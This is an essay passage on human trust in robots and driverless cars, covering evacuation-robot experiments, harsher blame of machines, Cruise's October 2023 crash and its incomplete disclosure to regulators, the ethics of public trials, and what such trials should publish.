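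Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, ran a much larger test online with 480 people. A robot guided each person through a simulated office, either directly or by way of a pointless figure of eight. Then an emergency began, with a 40-second countdown. In some versions, the robot led the person to an exit. In others, it stood still and pointed towards the next robot. A crowd sometimes ran the other way. The table shows how many people followed the robot:

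| Robot | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Leads the way, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Leads the way, earlier mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Points the way, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Points the way, earlier mistake | 19% | 3% |

Without a crowd, most people followed a robot that led the way, even if it had earlier taken them in a figure of eight. Far fewer followed one that only pointed. The leading robot was followed by 75 percent of people when it had made no earlier mistake and 60 percent when it had, but with 60 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8 percent of the time. The drop from 45 to 12 percent with a crowd is very unlikely to be due to chance. An earlier mistake may therefore matter most when people have somebody else to follow, which a hospital visitor alone with a robot does not.

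A robot that has made a mistake can also get more people to follow it without becoming more reliable. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) repeated the hardest version of the earlier experiment, with a crowd and a previous mistake by the robot, but had the robot display a message. When it asked people to follow "because I know the closest exit", 44 percent did, compared with 12 percent in the earlier experiment without a message. Both exits were equally far away, so the most persuasive message was false. When the robot gave the empty explanation "because I am a robot", 25 percent followed, but that increase could be due to chance.

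An apology can also restore trust in a robot without making it more reliable. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), 77 percent of participants trusted a robot less when it didn't acknowledge its errors, and 87 percent found an apology effective in restoring trust. Admitting an error gives people useful information, but the robot is just as likely to repeat the mistake unless somebody fixes the cause. It also can't apologise for a failure it hasn't detected.

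Sometimes trust recovers without an obvious reason. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) tested robots that help people bathe and eat. Trust in the bathing robot fell when errors first appeared and then returned almost to its starting level, although the errors continued. Participants may have become complacent or reasonably concluded that the errors were minor.

None of these experiments closely repeats the staged fire. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) says that physical tests of his group's simulation results have produced "mixed results". In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) used a real building evacuation, but with 14 people and to model how they move.

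*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a virtual-reality experiment that answers some of the objections. The robot tells participants that they may leave it and use any exit. It makes two navigation errors, and then a gunman attacks the building. For one group, the robot switches itself off, which shows what people do without its advice. For the others, it tries to lead them past nearby exits towards the gunman. The paper reports that participants take the crisis seriously, but gives no figures for how many follow the robot.

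Wagner also wants evacuation robots to act as authority figures, because they can't save people who don't follow them. But an authoritative robot would be more persuasive even when it was wrong. He therefore says nobody should deploy one without showing that it does no harm, and he rejects the argument that an untested robot is better than nothing.

### Judging machines more harshly than people

People can also be too hard on a machine. To test this, researchers describe the same accident to different groups and change only whether a person or software was driving. *Machines versus Humans* (Liu, Du and Xu, 2019) found that people judged a crash more severe and less acceptable when a self-driving car was involved. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, by De Freitas and colleagues, reports three later experiments on crashes that were somebody else's fault. Participants held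 the maker of an automated car more liable than a human driver in the same position, partly because they more readily imagined what the automated car could have done differently.

The bias doesn't appear everywhere. Awad and colleagues studied cars in which a person and software share control, and gave the result in their title, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). A company that keeps a human supervisor in the car may therefore attract less blame, whether or not the supervisor could have prevented the crash.

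People also want machines to be much safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, estimated that their participants wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 1.1 to 1.4 billion miles without a death to demonstrate this, which would take five to seven years at Waymo's pace of 4 million miles a week. Shariff and colleagues (2021) attribute part of this demand to drivers' belief that they are better than average. Drivers who believe this will see little benefit in a car that is only safer than the average driver.

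Some of the harshness is reasonable, because a software fault that causes one crash may be present in thousands of cars, whereas a drunk driver's crash is weak evidence about other drivers. A single crash should therefore change people's opinion of a fleet more than their opinion of human drivers. The experiments don't show how much more, and the right amount depends on what caused the crash, which the public usually learns from the company.

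### What Cruise left out in October 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The driver fled. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, but then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at around 7 miles an hour. She was seriously injured. Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback after a minor collision, but the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision.

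Cruise met regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. Cruise had planned to let its video "speak for itself", but connection problems interfered with the playback, and nobody told the regulators about the dragging. The firm found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to deceive them. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

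On October 24, California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging at their first meeting, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this and said it had played the full video.

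The effects of the crash and the incomplete disclosure are hard to separate because Cruise left out the worst part of the crash. The DMV took three weeks to suspend the permits, but for part of that time it apparently didn't know about the dragging, so the delay doesn't show that it would have tolerated the crash. A rough comparison is August 2023, when the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during an investigation after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. If Cruise had given a full account in October, the DMV might again have chosen a partial measure, but dragging an injured woman was a much more alarming failure.

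Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to correct a safety fault in how they behaved after a collision. The later fines were for what the company had told officials. It paid $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million under an agreement with NHTSA. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report.

Cruise clearly lost the trust of its regulators, and with it permission to operate, but the wider public's reaction is less certain. In the American Automobile Association's yearly survey, 68 percent of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars in early 2023 and 66 percent in early 2024. These figures give no sign that the case made Americans in general more afraid, though a national poll could easily miss a fall in trust in San Francisco.

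### Experiments on people who did not volunteer

The woman in San Francisco had not agreed to help anyone learn how driverless cars behave, and neither had the woman whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, regards introducing a new technology as an experiment on society, because some of its effects become known only once people use it. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he sets out 16 conditions for doing this responsibly. They fall into four groups:

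- **Avoiding harm.** The organisers have no other reasonable way to learn the same thing. They contain and monitor the risks, expand deliberately, avoid locking society into the technology, and are able and willing to stop.
- **Doing good.** They can reasonably expect a benefit to society, and it is clear who is responsible for what.
- **Respecting people's choices.** People know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw from it, and a democratically legitimate body has approved it.
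- **Justice.** Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, get extra protection or particularly benefit from it. The organisers share risks and benefits fairly, and reverse or compensate for any harm.

A hospital could meet most of these conditions by letting patients ask for a human porter and keeping the robot off certain wards. A robotaxi company would struggle to let people withdraw from a trial, because pedestrians can avoid its cars only by staying off the streets where they drive.

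University researchers face the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*, Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024) describe how hidden operators steered two wheeled rubbish bins around New York plazas for a total of 20 hours. Asking for consent beforehand would have changed how people behaved, so the researchers afterwards asked only the people who had interacted with the robots, not passers-by. They got written permission from the organisations that manage the plazas. The motors stopped as soon as an operator released a button.

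They justified this partly by saying that the research posed minimal risk, which is true of a slow rubbish bin but not of a car. Even this low-risk trial drew complaints. When the researchers moved the robots to a traffic island with a subway entrance and pharmacies nearby, many people said the robots were dangerous and got in the way. The researchers also tried to interview people who avoided the robots, because interviewing only those who approached would have made the public seem keener than it was.

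Defenders of road trials reply that people already face risks on the street that they haven't individually agreed to. Pedestrians don't approve each learner driver, delivery van or new model of car. If every resident had to agree, one person could block a trial that might save many lives.

The reply is a persuasive argument against requiring individual consent, but public permission is still needed. Society accepts learner drivers under rules made by elected governments, with a test at the end and a known person to hold responsible. Most people also benefit from being able to learn to drive. But a company that tests on public streets gains knowledge it can sell, while people nearby share the risk. Van de Poel's condition of democratic approval is a workable substitute for individual consent, especially if the body that approves the trial represents the people exposed to it and can end the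 trial.

### Trials that look like demonstrations

Public permission is also worth less if the trial isn't designed to find anything out. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, accuses developers of staging trials to make the technology look ready. Organisers can learn from a robot's failure in a real test, but in a demonstration failure embarrasses them, so they have reason to choose an easy route and keep helpers out of sight, as the delivery companies in Seoul did.

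British street trials had some features of both. In *Co-existence or displacement*, Marres (2020) followed government-funded trials of driverless vehicles in London, Milton Keynes and Coventry from 2016 to 2018. One of their main aims was to show that the vehicles could operate successfully on a complex, open road, but in many cases the organisers closed the streets to other users during the test. Officials also wanted the public to experience the technology, which is reasonable, but giving people that experience doesn't test whether the technology works.

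Criticism of trials as publicity can be overstated, because developers may also learn from them. A Jaguar Land Rover engineer said in a promotional video that predicting how pedestrians would react had been a "massive challenge". That is useful to know, and developers wouldn't have learned it on an empty test track.

Marres mainly criticises the trials for leaving out most of what matters socially. They treated life on the street as a series of interactions between a car and another road user, and did not examine whether people and vehicles could live alongside each other. For example, if a car stopped correctly for every cyclist but cyclists began avoiding the street because they didn't trust the car, the trial would record only successes. Marres thinks street trials could test the effects on society if their designers changed what they measured. She and her colleagues tried this in a driving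 simulator, where the arrival of automated vehicles led to social effects such as stigmatisation.

### What a trial should publish

People who share a street or hospital with an experimental robot are owed enough information to judge whether the experiment is worth the risk. That means publishing at least five things:

1. **Aims.** Before the trial starts, the organisers say what they want to find out and which result would count against the robot.
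2. **Stopping rules.** They name the events that will pause or end the trial and the person who decides. Afterwards, they report whether any of those events happened and what they did.
3. **Human interventions.** They count remote answers, remote steering and physical rescues separately.
4. **Failures.** They include near misses, abandoned software versions and errors that only an observer noticed.
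5. **Exposure.** They give the hours, distance and number of attempts, along with the places and conditions, so that anyone can calculate a rate.

A useful report can be short. For example, a hospital might write that its robot attempted 4,200 deliveries in 1,000 hours on two wards, needed staff help 38 times, and injured nobody. It might add that an observer who followed the robot for 100 of those hours counted nine navigation errors, six of which were in the robot's log.

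A reader can work out from these invented figures that the robot needed rescuing about once every 26 hours, that its log missed a third of the errors the observer saw, and that 1,000 hours is too short to rule out an injury every 333 hours. "More than 4,000 deliveries without an injury" would be equally true, but would lead the reader to trust the robot too much.

Companies fairly object that counts of remote requests can mislead, as Waymo argues, and that a company that publishes every failure may look worse than a rival that publishes none. But a company can explain what its figures mean, and regulators can remove this disadvantage by requiring the same figures from everyone. Voluntary publication is unlikely to be enough, since all seven developers refused to give Senator Markey their counts of human help.

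The company should report accidents faster, sending regulators the full video and a written timeline within a day or so. The timeline should continue until the vehicle has finally stopped and everyone is clear of it. The public version can leave out the video to protect the injured person, but it should include every movement the vehicle made after the first impact. If the company learns that its first account was incomplete, it should send a correction to everyone who received that account, including reporters.
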